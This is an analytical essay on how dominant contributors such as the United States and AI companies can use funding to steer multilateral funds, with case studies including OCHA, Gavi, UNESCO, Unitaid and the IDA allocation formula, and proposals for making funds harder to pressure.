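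In urgent cases, a powerful state may not want to rely on staff to guess what it wants. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argues that international organisations follow their rules most of the time but let the leading state override them when it has a pressing interest. Other members tolerate this because it is rare, and they would have little reason to take part if it happened constantly. The Security Council results fit his account fairly well, since UN aid to Council members rose in crisis years and hardly at all in quiet ones.

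### Using a fund to hide a favour

Dreher and colleagues give three reasons why a government with its own aid budget might still work through a multilateral fund. Other shareholders bear most of the cost. Paying the loan in instalments gives the government a way to punish the borrower later. The arrangement also hides the favour, which can suit both sides. An American president may not want voters to see money going to an unfriendly government, and that government may not want its public to see it taking American money.

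Economists call this last idea the "dirty work" hypothesis. The voting records described earlier support it, because the countries that gained through international lenders were the ones less close to the United States. Foncillas and colleagues add that it matters which party controls Congress. A president whose party controls Congress can reward allies openly. When the opposition controls it, bilateral aid is harder to get approved and hearings are more likely, so a discreet channel becomes more attractive. In their data, the World Bank lent more to non-allies that voted with the United States, but only when the American government was divided.

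They also explain why the Bank would reward non-allies in particular. Suppose a country of a given size and income normally gets $100 million. An American ally might already get $120 million, so a $30 million reward would bring it to $150 million and attract attention. A country that Washington dislikes might usually get $80 million, and the same reward would bring it to an unremarkable $110 million. An auditor who looked for countries receiving far more than the norm would notice only the ally's reward. To catch both, the auditor would have to compare each country's funding with what it received in the past.

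The claim about Congress is less secure. Dreher and colleagues looked for the same effect at the IMF, but it disappeared when they used various sets of control variables. Foncillas and colleagues reply, in effect, that the IMF is a poor place to look because its programmes are much rarer than American aid, far larger, and meant for economic crises. That's reasonable, but it means the evidence for the claim comes mainly from one institution.

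Pooling may thus make leverage less common but harder to see. The threat to Zambia's health funding became public because one government had written it down in a memo about its own money. If a government had instead spoken privately to a fund's management, the threat might never have become public.

### Other states do it too

Most of this research concerns the United States, partly because American records are good. Japan is a useful comparison because it is a leading shareholder of the Asian Development Bank, whose presidents have all been Japanese, and has long wanted a permanent seat on the Security Council. Lim and Vreeland found that Asian countries received more from the bank while they sat on the Council, especially after 1985, when Japan began to assert itself more there. Foncillas and colleagues report that most studies of other regional banks find similar favouritism towards the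 main shareholders' interests, though a few do not.

China may get a different benefit from the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it leads. Politicians and the public in India are quite suspicious of borrowing from China, but borrowing from this bank has attracted much less criticism. Even if the loans are sound, a lender that makes a powerful state's money acceptable to a rival could also make that state's influence acceptable.

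### How earmarking undoes a pool

A contributor that earmarks its money can make a fund's decisions itself instead of having to influence them. Reinsberg (2019), in *Do countries use foreign aid to buy geopolitical influence?*, calls earmarked money "multi-bi aid" because it passes through a multilateral body under partly bilateral control. The money is often held in a special fund, and the body's formal governing board generally does not oversee how that fund is allocated.

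An earmark changes how a fund divides its money only when the fund has too little unrestricted money to offset it. Suppose a fund plans to spend $50 million in Malawi and $50 million in Yemen. One contributor gives $50 million for Malawi only, and another gives $50 million without restrictions. The staff can spend all the unrestricted money in Yemen, and both countries get what the fund intended. If the second contributor gives only $10 million, Yemen gets at most $10 million, and the first contributor has in effect decided the allocation without casting a vote.

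Small and middling powers also use earmarks for political ends. Reinsberg studied how aid from up to 35 rich donor countries changed when they campaigned for temporary seats on the UN Security Council between 1995 and 2016. Earmarked aid increased during campaigns, specifically among donors whose aid agencies had little experience, whose domestic governance was weaker, or who were more internationally oriented. An inexperienced donor cannot quickly set up projects abroad, but it can pay a UN body to run one in a country whose vote it wants. Australia, for example, gave aid through a UN organisation to win support in Ethiopia.

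The General Assembly elects Council members by secret ballot, which makes vote buying in these campaigns harder to enforce, because a donor cannot check that Ethiopia, for example, voted as promised. Donors evidently still try. Reinsberg found fifteen news reports over about twenty years that explicitly connected aid pledges with a candidacy, and there were presumably other pledges that no one reported.

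Little humanitarian aid is properly pooled. InterAction's *U.N. Humanitarian Funding Mechanisms*, a guide from an alliance of American charities, puts the UN's country-based pooled funds at about 3 to 6 percent of humanitarian spending in a crisis. These funds received $1 billion in 2025. Some of the rest is also unearmarked, because governments give UN agencies general funding. But a fund's staff usually have little unearmarked money to offset the contributors' preferences.

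### The American agreement with OCHA

In December 2025 the United States agreed to put $2 billion into the pooled funds managed by the UN's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA). That was twice what all contributors together had given the funds that year. Normally each fund covers one country or crisis. A senior UN official there, the humanitarian coordinator, chooses which agencies and charities get grants, with advice from a board of contributors, UN agencies and charities. A contributor cannot direct how its money is spent within the fund.

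OCHA had little bargaining power. American humanitarian contributions to the UN had fallen from $14.1 billion in 2024 to about $3.38 billion in 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *US pledges 2 billion in new UN model* (2025). The U.S. Department of State's *More Lives Saved for Fewer Taxpayer Dollars* (2025) said that UN agencies would have to "adapt, shrink, or die".

The new money was for 17 named countries, with a small share for OCHA's global emergency fund. The UN only partly chose the countries. According to the transcript in UNOG Newsroom's *OCHA* (2025), OCHA's head, Tom Fletcher, said at the signing that his office had prioritized 21 crises and that the American list did not match exactly. Afghanistan and Yemen were very high on the UN list but absent from the American one. Gaza was also missing, although the United States said it would fund relief there separately.

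Jeremy Lewin, the State Department official in charge of foreign aid, said Afghanistan and Yemen were excluded because inspectors had found that aid to Afghanistan was reaching the Taliban, and the government had similar evidence about Yemen. A contributor with no other interest in either country would also worry about stolen aid, so this is an ordinary reason to withhold money, but a less convincing reason to refuse all aid. When a BBC reporter asked about clinics for Afghan mothers and babies, Lewin answered that no American aid to the country would continue for now.

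By May, when the United States had just added $1.8 billion, he was describing the choice differently. *US pledges new humanitarian aid to UN* (Lewis and Brunnstrom, 2026) quotes him as saying that American assistance was "focused on the places where we have a foreign policy interest". He said that the list left out some countries where American interests and OCHA's priorities did not align, and that 92 percent of the money had gone to countries OCHA ranked as most in need. Both statements can be true because the two lists overlap heavily.

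There is a good case for the agreement. According to OCHA figures reported in Mishra (2026), *UN welcomes $1.8 billion US boost for humanitarian operations*, the first $2 billion tripled the pooled money available in the chosen countries, six of which had started the year with none. In four months it helped reach 14.4 million people, of whom more than six million got food and 10.4 million got access to safe water. The United States used to make hundreds of separate grants to UN agencies, and moving money between them when needs changed could take a long time. A coordinator in Sudan can now do this much faster. The Center for Global Development called the new model "a valuable reform", but one that would only soften the effect of much larger cuts.

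Critics doubt that the money is really pooled. Courtney Blake, who used to manage the American aid agency's relationship with OCHA, said that "these aren't functioning like pooled funds", according to Devex's *State channeling much of aid via UN Office* (2026). Local organisations were due to get 13 percent of the American money, compared with 46 percent of what the country funds gave out in 2024. A six-month limit on spending may have contributed to the low share, because large agencies can spend quickly. allAfrica's *Who Should Run Pooled Funds?* reports that the second contribution has a twelve-month limit. It also reports that some people blame the low share on rules that penalised local applicants.

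InterAction disagrees, maintaining that the agreement gives the United States no power to earmark and that American money sits in separate sub-accounts only so that people can track it. This may be right for individual projects, since the UN's coordinators still approve the grants, but it is hard to accept for earmarking by country. Lewin spoke of a "separate pocket" requiring close coordination with the United States, and said that his government had "improved the earmarking process". The State Department's announcement also promised "negative earmarks", which are lists of things the money may not pay for.

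In InterAction's February table of expected amounts, about $525 million of the $1.85 billion listed for particular places was for countries without a UN Humanitarian Response Plan, the document that normally guides these funds. They included Kenya, Uganda and three countries in Central America. A country can lack such a plan and still need aid. Bangladesh, also in this group, shelters a huge number of Rohingya refugees. But a fund that ranked countries by hunger or deaths would be unlikely to give $150 million to El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras and little or nothing to Yemen.

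Lewin argued that the exclusions did not harm the humanitarian sector because other contributors could pay for what the United States would not. That would be true if OCHA had plenty of unrestricted money, but by mid-May it had raised $7.38 billion of the $23 billion it wanted for the year. Xinhua's *UN allocates 160 mln USD for humanitarian aid in 12 humanitarian countries* (2026) reports that OCHA's emergency fund did send money to Afghanistan and Yemen in October, but $150 million had to cover twelve countries, while the American list had set aside $200 million for Sudan alone.

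Choosing which countries receive money is not yet political leverage. The critics object to who was left out and how the money was spent, but they do not allege that any government had to change its policy to get on the list. The agreement does make such a demand easier, because Washington added Venezuela and Lebanon in May and governments now know that it can change the list. *Further Details on US $2 billion contribution to UN Programs* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the underlying memorandum is confidential, so it is difficult for outsiders to know what other terms it might contain.

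The United States has also kept funding channels other than OCHA's pooled funds. In December the State Department said it expected eventually to send all its money for UN humanitarian work through the pooled funds. In June, however, it announced more than $1 billion for two UN agencies, the World Food Programme and UNICEF (Global Issues' *US makes $1 billion contribution to UN child rights and food agencies* (2026)). A contributor that can move its money between channels can favour the one that offers the terms it wants.

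### Whether some control is the price of support

Fletcher defended the agreement partly by saying that a month earlier he would have expected the American contribution to be zero. He said he would have loved generous, unearmarked, multi-year funding, but little was on offer.

Stone's theory gives a general reason to expect this. A powerful state can always act alone, so it will join an organisation only if membership serves it at least as well. Strict rules would bind it in the cases it cares about most, so the other members let it keep some informal control. In return, it contributes money and follows the rules the rest of the time. If he is right, a fund that shut out all political influence might be fair but have no money to distribute.

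The argument is strongest for a dominant contributor that a fund cannot work without, and weaker for other contributors. By May, 65 governments had contributed to OCHA's appeal, and most of them must have had little hope of steering it. Some may give because they want the fund to succeed, or for the credit. OCHA could hardly turn down $2 billion, but a fund with twenty medium-sized contributors could manage without one that asked for too much.

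The amount of control the dominant state gets also matters. In Stone's bargain, interventions are exceptions to a rule that otherwise holds. The OCHA agreement has the advantage of being more open, but it also gives the United States broader control, because the American choice of countries governs nearly all of the American money from the start. A designer who accepted Stone's argument could offer narrower control. For instance, a fund could let a contributor keep its own money out of a country if the contributor published its reasons, and then redistribute that money by a fixed rule. The contributor could still punish a government by withholding money, but it couldn't redirect that money to a friendly one.

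Like a powerful state, an AI company can demand control over a fund when it pledges money, because it could instead keep the money or give it away itself. Anthropic, for now, wholly owns the fund it has set up. But a company can also hand over shares permanently in a single transfer, whereas a fund usually has to persuade governments again for each contribution.

Fund staff would probably anticipate a company's wishes much as they anticipate a powerful state's. Suppose a fund gets most of its money from one AI company, and a recipient government opens a competition case against that company. The fund's staff would realise, without being told, that the company might not welcome a generous new programme in that country. If the fund still held the company's shares, staff would have another reason for caution, since a costly judgment could reduce the fund's wealth.

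The home government of a company that finances a fund could pressure the company or block a payment, even if the government itself contributed nothing. A fund with corporate money might not need an American contribution, but it would still need the American government not to interfere, and officials could ask for something in return for that too.

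## Choosing a source of money that cannot be withdrawn as a threat

A government or company can use a fund's money as a threat only if it can cut off the money soon enough to matter. Funds have five main sources of money: replenishments, assessed dues, automatic levies, endowments and contractual profit shares such as the Windfall Clause. Assessed dues are the shares of a fund's budget that its members owe under a treaty. An automatic levy collects a small part of the value of a transaction, such as a plane ticket sale, without anyone deciding on each payment.

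| Source | Who can stop the money | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary replenishment | Any contributor, for its own part | At once, even after a pledge |
| Assessed dues | Any member state, by defaulting or leaving | At the next payment date |
| Automatic levy | The legislature or treaty members that set it | Usually a year or more, though a market crash can cut the yield within months |
| Endowment | A court or government that freezes or seizes the assets | Rarely, but possibly overnight |
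| Contractual profit share | The company, by keeping profits low or changing the terms | In any financial year |

### Gavi and the mercury preservative

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, buys vaccines for poor countries and depends mostly on periodic pledges from donors. The United States has supplied about 13 percent of Gavi's money since 2000, according to CIDRAP's *State Department agrees to reinstate vaccine funding for Gavi*. In 2024 the Biden administration pledged another $1.6 billion over five years.

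The United States dropped that pledge after the change of president. At Gavi's fundraising meeting in Brussels in June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the American health secretary, said by video that the United States would pay nothing more until Gavi had "re-earned the public trust". The meeting raised between $9.5 billion and $10.5 billion, against a target of $11.9 billion to $13 billion. Devex's *A $3B funding shortfall leaves Gavi’s board trying to fill the gaps* noted that Kennedy had waited until the meeting to confirm the loss, which left other contributors little time to make it up.

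In January 2026 the US health department demanded that Gavi produce a plan, with a timetable, for removing the preservative thimerosal from every vaccine it supplies. According to CIDRAP's *US pressures Gavi to phase out use of thimerosal-containing vaccines*, the department said the United States would withhold new funding and suspend Gavi's access to a US government credit line until Gavi produced the plan and began to carry it out.

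Thimerosal is a mercury-based preservative that stops bacteria and fungi from growing in vaccine vials. It matters most in vials that hold several doses, because each new needle could contaminate what is left. About 14 percent of Gavi's vaccines contain it, including the five-in-one injection that protects babies against diseases including diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Poor countries rely on multi-dose vials because they are cheaper and easier to keep cold than single-dose vials.

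There is strong evidence that thimerosal is safe. The World Health Organization (WHO) has concluded that the small amounts in vaccines do no harm. According to Health Policy Watch's *US Freezes All Funds to Gavi Over Vaccine Preservative Thimerosal*, the American government's own drug regulator has found no ill effects beyond minor reactions at the injection site, and compares the mercury in a dose with that in a small can of tuna. American autism diagnoses kept rising after manufacturers took thimerosal out of routine childhood vaccines around 2001, which is evidence against the link to autism that Kennedy and his allies claim.

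The health department's better argument was that poor countries should get vaccines that meet the same standard as American, Canadian and European ones. This has some appeal, but rich countries gave up thimerosal as a precaution, and they could afford single-dose vials. Gavin Yamey, a professor of global health at Duke University, told CIDRAP that a sudden switch away from thimerosal would mean changing everything from the factory to the clinic, and that researchers would have to test any replacement preservative.

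On 29 July 2026 the State Department announced that it would release $600 million for Gavi, which Congress had approved for fiscal years 2025 and 2026. *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, quotes the department as saying that Gavi had committed "to work towards transitioning mercury-containing vaccines" and to widen access to newer alternatives.

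Gavi's board does not seem to have decided to remove the preservative thimerosal. Gavi's (2026) account of the board's meeting on 1 and 2 July covers vaccination targets, payments to health workers and African manufacturing but does not mention it. The agenda in Gavi's *Board papers* (2026) has no item on it either, although it lists a closed session on 30 June for an unspecified decision. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Gavi Welcomes Restoration of US Funding*, reports Gavi's reply that any changes to its vaccines remained "subject to Gavi Board approval" and would depend on demand from countries, manufacturing capacity and cost. The board next meets on 9 and 10 December.

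Gavi may therefore have promised little beyond what it was already doing. Since 2023 it has supported a six-in-one vaccine that adds polio and does not need thimerosal, and it said that a shortage of money had delayed the switch. According to a paper for the July meeting (Gavi, 2026), Gavi paused countries' applications for new vaccines, including the six-in-one, in May 2025 because it did not know how much the replenishment would raise. The United States contributed to this uncertainty, which slowed the switch it was demanding.

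It is also unclear how much Gavi's commitment contributed to the release. The $600 million would have expired on 30 September. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee that allocates federal spending, had been pressing the State Department to pay, and she credited that pressure for the release. The department could hardly have withheld the money much longer without a fight with Republicans in Congress.

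The demand was closer to attempted capture than to political leverage in the strict sense. Vaccine ingredients are relevant to a vaccine fund, but the demand would have made Gavi's choices follow one official's beliefs at the expense of vaccinating as many children as possible. Still, the same threat would have worked for any demand. The $600 million is only about 6 percent of Gavi's $10.2 billion budget for 2026 to 2030, yet it was enough to get a public commitment on which vaccines poor countries will receive.

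The United States lost its seat on Gavi's board because it withheld the money, Devex's *Scoop* reported. Gavi's contributor governments divide five board seats among themselves according to how much each has committed. The State Department expects to get the seat back, but it has also said that future support will depend on "implementation of reforms", so Gavi could face the same problem next year.

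### UNESCO and the limits of a treaty

A government can withhold dues even though, unlike pledges, it owes them by law. The United States owed 22 percent of the regular budget of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. On 31 October 2011, UNESCO's members voted 107 to 14 to admit Palestine. Two American laws, from 1990 and 1994, forbid payments to any UN body that gives Palestine full membership, and neither allowed the president to make an exception. The United States cancelled a payment of about $60 million due that November.

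UNESCO had almost no way to collect unpaid dues. A member that falls about two years behind loses its vote in the agency's General Conference, as the United States did in 2013, but no court can make it pay. The United States eventually owed more than $600 million. It left at the end of 2018, returned in 2023 after Congress passed a waiver, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026.

The cut did not achieve its most obvious aim, since Palestine is still a member. It probably worked better as a warning. Ban Ki-moon, then UN secretary-general, said further applications would benefit nobody because other agencies would lose American money too. Palestinian leaders put most of their plans to apply on hold. The laws were effective partly because they left nothing to negotiate, so any agency that admitted Palestine knew it would lose its American money.

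UNESCO has also become harder to threaten. Other contributors gave more after 2011, and by 2025 American money made up only about 8 percent of its total budget. That adjustment took more than a decade, during which UNESCO cut staff and programmes.

### How large a reserve would have to be

A reserve pays for the years it takes to find other contributors. Suppose a fund spends $10 billion a year and loses a contributor that supplied 30 percent of it. The gap is $3 billion a year, so covering it for three years takes:

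$10 billion × 0.30 × 3 = $9 billion

Investment returns help only slightly. If the reserve earns 2 percent a year above inflation and the fund draws on it at the start of each year, the fund needs 3 + 3/1.02 + 3/1.02², or about $8.8 billion. Either way, it must hold almost a full year's spending in reserve while people who need the money go without. If it saved $500 million a year, building the reserve would take 18 years.

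Capping each contributor at 10 percent would shrink the gap and reduce the cost of the same protection to $3 billion. Alternatively, the fund could cover the whole gap in the first year, two thirds in the second and one third in the third, which would take $6 billion and give recipients time to adjust. A cautious fund would plan for more than one contributor to leave, since Gavi lost its American money while other rich countries were also cutting back.

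Borrowing is a poor substitute for a reserve. In July Gavi's board approved drawing up to €500 million from a facility at the European Investment Bank. Contributors' pledges back that loan, so it helps when money arrives late but not when a contributor refuses to pay. A government can also suspend a credit line for the same reasons it suspends a grant, as Washington did in January.

### Levies that collect themselves

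A levy raises money without repeated appeals to donors. The Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects such as flood defences in developing countries, got one under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Projects that reduced emissions in developing countries earned carbon credits, which companies in rich countries could buy to meet their own emissions limits. The fund received 2 percent of most projects' credits, and the World Bank sold them on its behalf. The fund's income from the levy therefore depended on the price of credits. A wind farm that earned 100,000 credits would hand over 2,000, which would bring in €30,000 at €15 each but €800 at 40 cents.

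The price of carbon credits fell from around €15 or more in 2008 to below €1 by the end of 2012. Recession had reduced European companies' demand while the supply of credits kept growing, and the European Union had restricted which credits its companies could use. That restriction helped to destroy most of the Adaptation Fund's independent income, although it was made for other reasons and nobody was trying to put pressure on the fund.

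The levy has raised a little over $200 million in total, and since the crash the fund has relied mainly on donations. These have also been volatile. Governments pledged a record $356 million in 2021, but less than half of the fund's $300 million target in 2024 and again in 2025. Developing countries hold most of the seats on the fund's board, but those seats are less valuable when rich countries decide each year how much money there is to allocate. The carbon market set up under the Paris Agreement gives the fund a larger share of credits, 5 percent, but their price is just as hard to predict.

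Air travel has been a steadier source of tax revenue. France, Brazil, Chile, Norway and the United Kingdom founded Unitaid in 2006 to make treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria cheaper and easier to get. France began charging passengers between €1 and €40 a ticket, depending on class and distance. The charge brought in roughly €160 million to €200 million a year, most of it for Unitaid, and raised more than €1 billion in total within about eight years. It did not ruin French aviation, as airlines had warned it would. But the pandemic reduced traffic at French airports by about 70 percent in 2020.

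Unitaid never became independent of its contributors. Only about ten countries adopted a ticket levy, most of them with few air passengers, and France has provided more than half of Unitaid's money. Several other governments give from their ordinary budgets. France capped the amount of the tax that went to development, and since 2025 it has paid for this work through its ordinary budget, which parliament votes on every year. Passengers still pay the tax, and now pay more, but the revenue no longer goes automatically to global health.

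A levy on AI would be safer if companies paid the fund directly. The international funds that compensate victims of tanker oil spills already work this way. Companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea in a member country pay them directly, so the money never enters a national budget. AI companies could similarly pay for each unit of computing power they operate. But the United States never joined the current oil spill fund, and an AI levy without American participation would miss much of the industry. If Stone is right that powerful states support institutions they can sometimes control, the United States will probably be reluctant to give an international fund its own tax.

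### Profit shares and who can change them

A company can bind itself by contract without waiting for a treaty, but whoever controls the company may be able to change the arrangement later. OpenAI used to cap what its investors could earn and promised everything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it abolished the caps in a restructuring that gave the nonprofit ordinary shares instead. The nonprofit may well end up richer, but the people who were supposed to benefit from the surplus had no vote on the change.

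Weiss (2026, *Arizona State Law Journal*) argues that profit caps are frequently ineffective or easy to circumvent, especially when shareholders have strategic aims or can benefit indirectly. Profit shares have the same weakness. A cloud provider that owns part of an AI developer could take its gains by charging the developer more for computing, leaving little profit to share.

A better contract would base payments on revenue, which is harder to hide than profit, and would make the fund a party so that it could sue. The company would still have a strong incentive to dispute the fund's claim. In a bankruptcy, the fund would have to wait with the other creditors.

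### Who owns the shares

Shares avoid most of these problems once a fund owns them outright. Anthropic has not taken that step. It is putting its 5 percent into a limited liability company (LLC) that it wholly owns, and says it chose this over a charity "to give adjustability between different forms of giving". In economic terms, Anthropic gives nothing away until the shares, or the money from selling them, reach somebody else. Before then, a future board could change the plan, and anyone who bought Anthropic would also acquire the LLC.

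The founders' separate promises to give away their own wealth are weaker still, because the founders can revoke them. DeVaan, a researcher who has studied the donations of the very rich, told Fortune (2026) that AI companies cannot be responsible "for their own definition of what their altruistic mandate is" and that the public should decide.

Anthropic has a reason for wanting flexibility. It gives the example of workers who lose their jobs to AI, and says the pace of progress may call for bolder approaches than anyone has planned. A charity set up this year with a narrow purpose might look badly designed by 2030. But a company can leave the use of the money open and still give up the power to take it back. It could, for example, keep the LLC for a year while it works out the details, but commit to a binding date for transferring the shares to an independent owner.

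That owner could be a charitable foundation. Its assets would have to be used permanently for its charitable purpose, and in the United States a state attorney general can take trustees to court for misusing them. American private foundations must spend about 5 percent of their investment assets a year. Tax law also generally prevents a private foundation and its insiders, who include major donors, from together holding more than 20 percent of a company's voting shares. A foundation that received a founder's stake might therefore have to sell much of it within a few years, which could make the foundation more independent.

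A purpose trust is another possibility. Trustees hold the assets to carry out a stated purpose, such as paying cash to people below a certain income, and the trust needs no named beneficiaries. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the body that elects some of Anthropic's directors as a purpose trust under Delaware law. However, that trust exists to influence the company and does not hold the shares promised to the new fund.

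Under either form, someone outside has to be able to enforce the promise. When Anthropic explained the trust, it said that the rights to elect, remove and sue a company's directors "belong exclusively to the stockholders". A family in Malawi that expected money from a company's LLC would have none of these rights. A trust deed could give an independent enforcer the power to sue on the family's behalf.

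The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had an independent board with written powers to protect its social mission, but its owner could still override the board. Unilever had agreed to this arrangement when it bought the company in 2000. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. The board could object to what Unilever did next, but Unilever owned the business and sold the Israeli operation to a local company that would continue the sales. Unilever later spun off its ice cream division. Fortune (2026) draws a parallel with the guardians of AI companies.

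Giving a fund an endowment that nobody can take back has a serious drawback. Contributors can no longer put pressure on the fund by stopping payments if it wastes money or protects corrupt officials. The fund's rules could replace that check by letting an outside auditor or a large majority of its members suspend spending for published reasons, so that no single contributor could do so over a grievance.

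### What a stake would pay

Suppose a fund owned shares worth between $48 billion and $100 billion, a range that includes the $74 billion stake in Anthropic's LLC. Paying out 4 percent a year would yield:

$48 billion × 0.04 = $1.92 billion

$100 billion × 0.04 = $4 billion

The World Bank estimated in 2025 that about 808 million people were living in extreme poverty, on less than $3 a day. Divided equally, the money would give each of them between $2.40 and $5 a year. It could instead pay a dollar a day to between 5 and 11 million people. Paying a dollar a day to all 808 million would cost $295 billion a year, which would require an endowment of about $7.4 trillion at 4 percent a year.

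The United States used to give Gavi about $300 million a year. An endowment of $7.5 billion, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's promised stake, would replace that at a 4 percent payout. It could not end extreme poverty, but it could protect a programme whose interruption would be especially harmful, such as HIV treatment or routine vaccination. Voluntary contributions could then pay for work that can more easily expand and shrink.

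These calculations assume that the shares hold their value. A fast-growing AI company may pay no dividends, in which case the fund has to sell shares to get its 4 percent. If it sold 4 percent of its remaining shares every year, it would have half of them left after 17 years, and it could keep up its payments only if the share price rose.

A fall in the share price would reduce payments sooner. If a $100 billion stake lost half its value, a 4 percent payout would drop from $4 billion to $2 billion. If the payout were based on the average value over three years, it would first drop to $3.3 billion, then keep falling if the price stayed low. The Packard Foundation, which held much of its wealth in shares of the technology companies Hewlett-Packard and Agilent, saw its assets fall from roughly $13 billion at the end of 1999 to about $5 billion three years later. It dismissed staff and made deep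 cuts to its grants.

### The home government's power over the company

A government with no power over the fund may still be able to damage the company whose shares the fund holds. The clearest example so far is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one.

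According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This reasoning matters for other AI companies because most AI developers have the same ability. If an administration disliked where a company's fund was sending money, it could threaten the company's contracts and rely on the company to pressure the fund. It would not need a law against the transfers.

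No such threat against a fund is publicly known, and the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with Anthropic's giving. The government's power also has limits, since a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Investors do not seem to have been very worried either. On 23 November, after the appeals court's ruling, the fund's stake was worth about $74 billion at the market price of Anthropic's shares.

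Smaller authorities can apply pressure too. After Ben & Jerry's decision in 2021, seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. That was a small part of the company's value, but Unilever also found the subsidiary troublesome for other reasons.

Moving a fund's legal seat to Geneva or Nairobi might change which sanctions law it has to follow, but the fund would still own shares in an American company. Holding shares in several AI companies would protect it against trouble at one of them. It would offer less protection against pressure from the US government, because most of the leading AI developers and chip designers outside China are American. Shares in Chinese companies would expose the fund to pressure from the Chinese government.

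An AI-financed fund would be better protected if it sold its stake in AI companies, perhaps a tenth of the original stake each year, and bought assets around the world. The Wellcome Trust in London once owned all of a drug company, sold its shares in stages from 1986, and became one of the world's richest medical charities, with a broad portfolio. By selling, the fund would lose some of the gains if AI companies kept growing. Since its purpose is to share those gains with people whom AI leaves behind, it could keep a small part of the stake. Even a portfolio spread across the world's stock markets would have more than half its money in American companies, so the fund would also need to hold bonds or property outside the United States, probably at a lower return.

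## Writing the rule that decides who gets how much

A fund that owns its assets still has to divide the income from them, and whoever divides it can reward or punish countries. Suppose a powerful government wants Malawi to lose $20 million for voting against it at the United Nations. If officials set each country's share separately, the government has to persuade only a few of them, and they can easily find a respectable reason for the cut. If a published formula sets the shares, someone has to alter Malawi's data or rewrite the formula. Rewriting it would also change the payments to dozens of uninvolved countries, whose governments would want to know why.

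This protection depends on which numbers go into the formula. A government or a fund's staff would find it fairly hard to fake a population figure, but a score for good government is a matter of opinion.

### The World Bank's formula

The International Development Association (IDA) is the World Bank's fund for poor countries. It has about $100 billion to give or lend on easy terms over the three years to June 2028. The International Development Association's *Additions to IDA Resources* (2025) sets out the formula that divides most of this money. Each country gets a weight:

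weight = rating³ × population × income^−0.125

Its share of the money is its own weight divided by the sum of all the countries' weights. "Income" means gross national income per person, and the negative exponent gives richer countries a little less. The rating has three parts:

rating = 0.24 × policy + 0.68 × governance + 0.08 × portfolio

World Bank staff score each country from 1 to 6 on sixteen criteria. "Policy" is the average of the scores for economic management, for structural policies such as trade, and for social inclusion. "Governance" covers the other five criteria, which are property rights, budgeting, tax collection, public administration, and transparency and corruption. "Portfolio" reflects how many of the Bank's existing projects in the country are in trouble.

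In this example, three invented countries share $1 billion a year. The example leaves out IDA's minimum payments and caps for now. All three countries start with a rating of 3.2, and then Avaria's rises to 3.6.

| Country | People | Income per person | Payment with all ratings at 3.2 | Payment after Avaria's rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avaria | 20 million | $400 | $217 million | $283 million |
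| Belona | 30 million | $800 | $299 million | $274 million |
| Costria | 50 million | $1,000 | $484 million | $443 million |

The rating is the same for everyone at first, so it cancels out, leaving weights of 9.46, 13.01 and 21.08. Raising Avaria's rating from 3.2 to 3.6 multiplies its weight by (3.6 ÷ 3.2)³, or 1.42, to 13.47. This increases the total weight from 43.55 to 47.56 and Avaria's share from 21.7 to 28.3 percent. Avaria's payment rises by 30 percent, less than its weight, because the total fund is fixed. Belona and Costria each lose about 8 percent although nothing in either country has changed, which gives them a good reason to check Avaria's score.

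Poverty has little effect in this formula. Halving a country's income per person raises its weight by 9 percent, while raising its rating from 3.2 to 3.3 adds nearly 10 percent. In the first round, Avaria gets $10.86 per person and Costria gets $9.68, although the average Costrian has two and a half times the income of the average Avarian.

Ratings used to matter even more. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the International Development Association Country Allocation System* (2026) reports that IDA lowered the exponent on the rating from 5 to 4 in its seventeenth funding round to get more money to the poorest countries, and then to 3 in the next round, where it has stayed. With an exponent of 5, Avaria's improvement would have raised its weight by 80 percent.

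### Where officials regain discretion

One extra point on three of the five governance criteria would raise Avaria's rating from 3.2 to 3.6, because each criterion makes up 0.68 ÷ 5, or 0.136, of the rating. Half a point more for transparency and corruption alone would bring Avaria about $11 million a year, and two honest economists could easily disagree by half a point. The Bank gives its country teams the same questions and guidance, has reviewers compare the results across regions, and publishes both the scores and the allocations. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic, but they cannot easily check the opinions behind the scores.

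Exceptions to the formula give officials more discretion than ratings do. The formula distributed 91.5 percent of IDA's money in its fifteenth funding round but only 58.1 percent in each of the last two, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group. Much of the rest goes through "windows", separate pots for purposes such as regional projects or crises, and through top-ups for fragile states. A country at risk of serious conflict can get up to 75 percent more than its formula amount, and one emerging from conflict can get up to double. The Bank uses numerical tests, such as conflict deaths per 100,000 people, but may also weigh other evidence of risk, and its managers can adjust the top-up each year if progress disappoints them.

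These exceptions have sensible purposes, and nothing suggests that IDA uses them mainly for favours. But doubling Avaria's payment would be worth $217 million, far more than anyone could gain for it by slightly raising a score. The Bank's internal auditors concluded in 2025 that the procedures for the windows worked, but noted that management had no way to confirm that staff had applied all the mandatory access rules.

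Someone also has to decide which countries the formula covers. IDA's income limit is currently $1,325 per person, which is easy to check. A country must also be unable to borrow elsewhere on reasonable terms, which is a matter of judgement, and some small states qualify despite higher incomes. To get extra money for supporting refugees, a country needs a protection framework that the Bank, after consulting the UN refugee agency, considers adequate. A new fund could avoid most of these judgements by admitting every country below an income limit and reducing payments gradually as incomes approach it, so that no government had to ask for an exception when it passed the limit.

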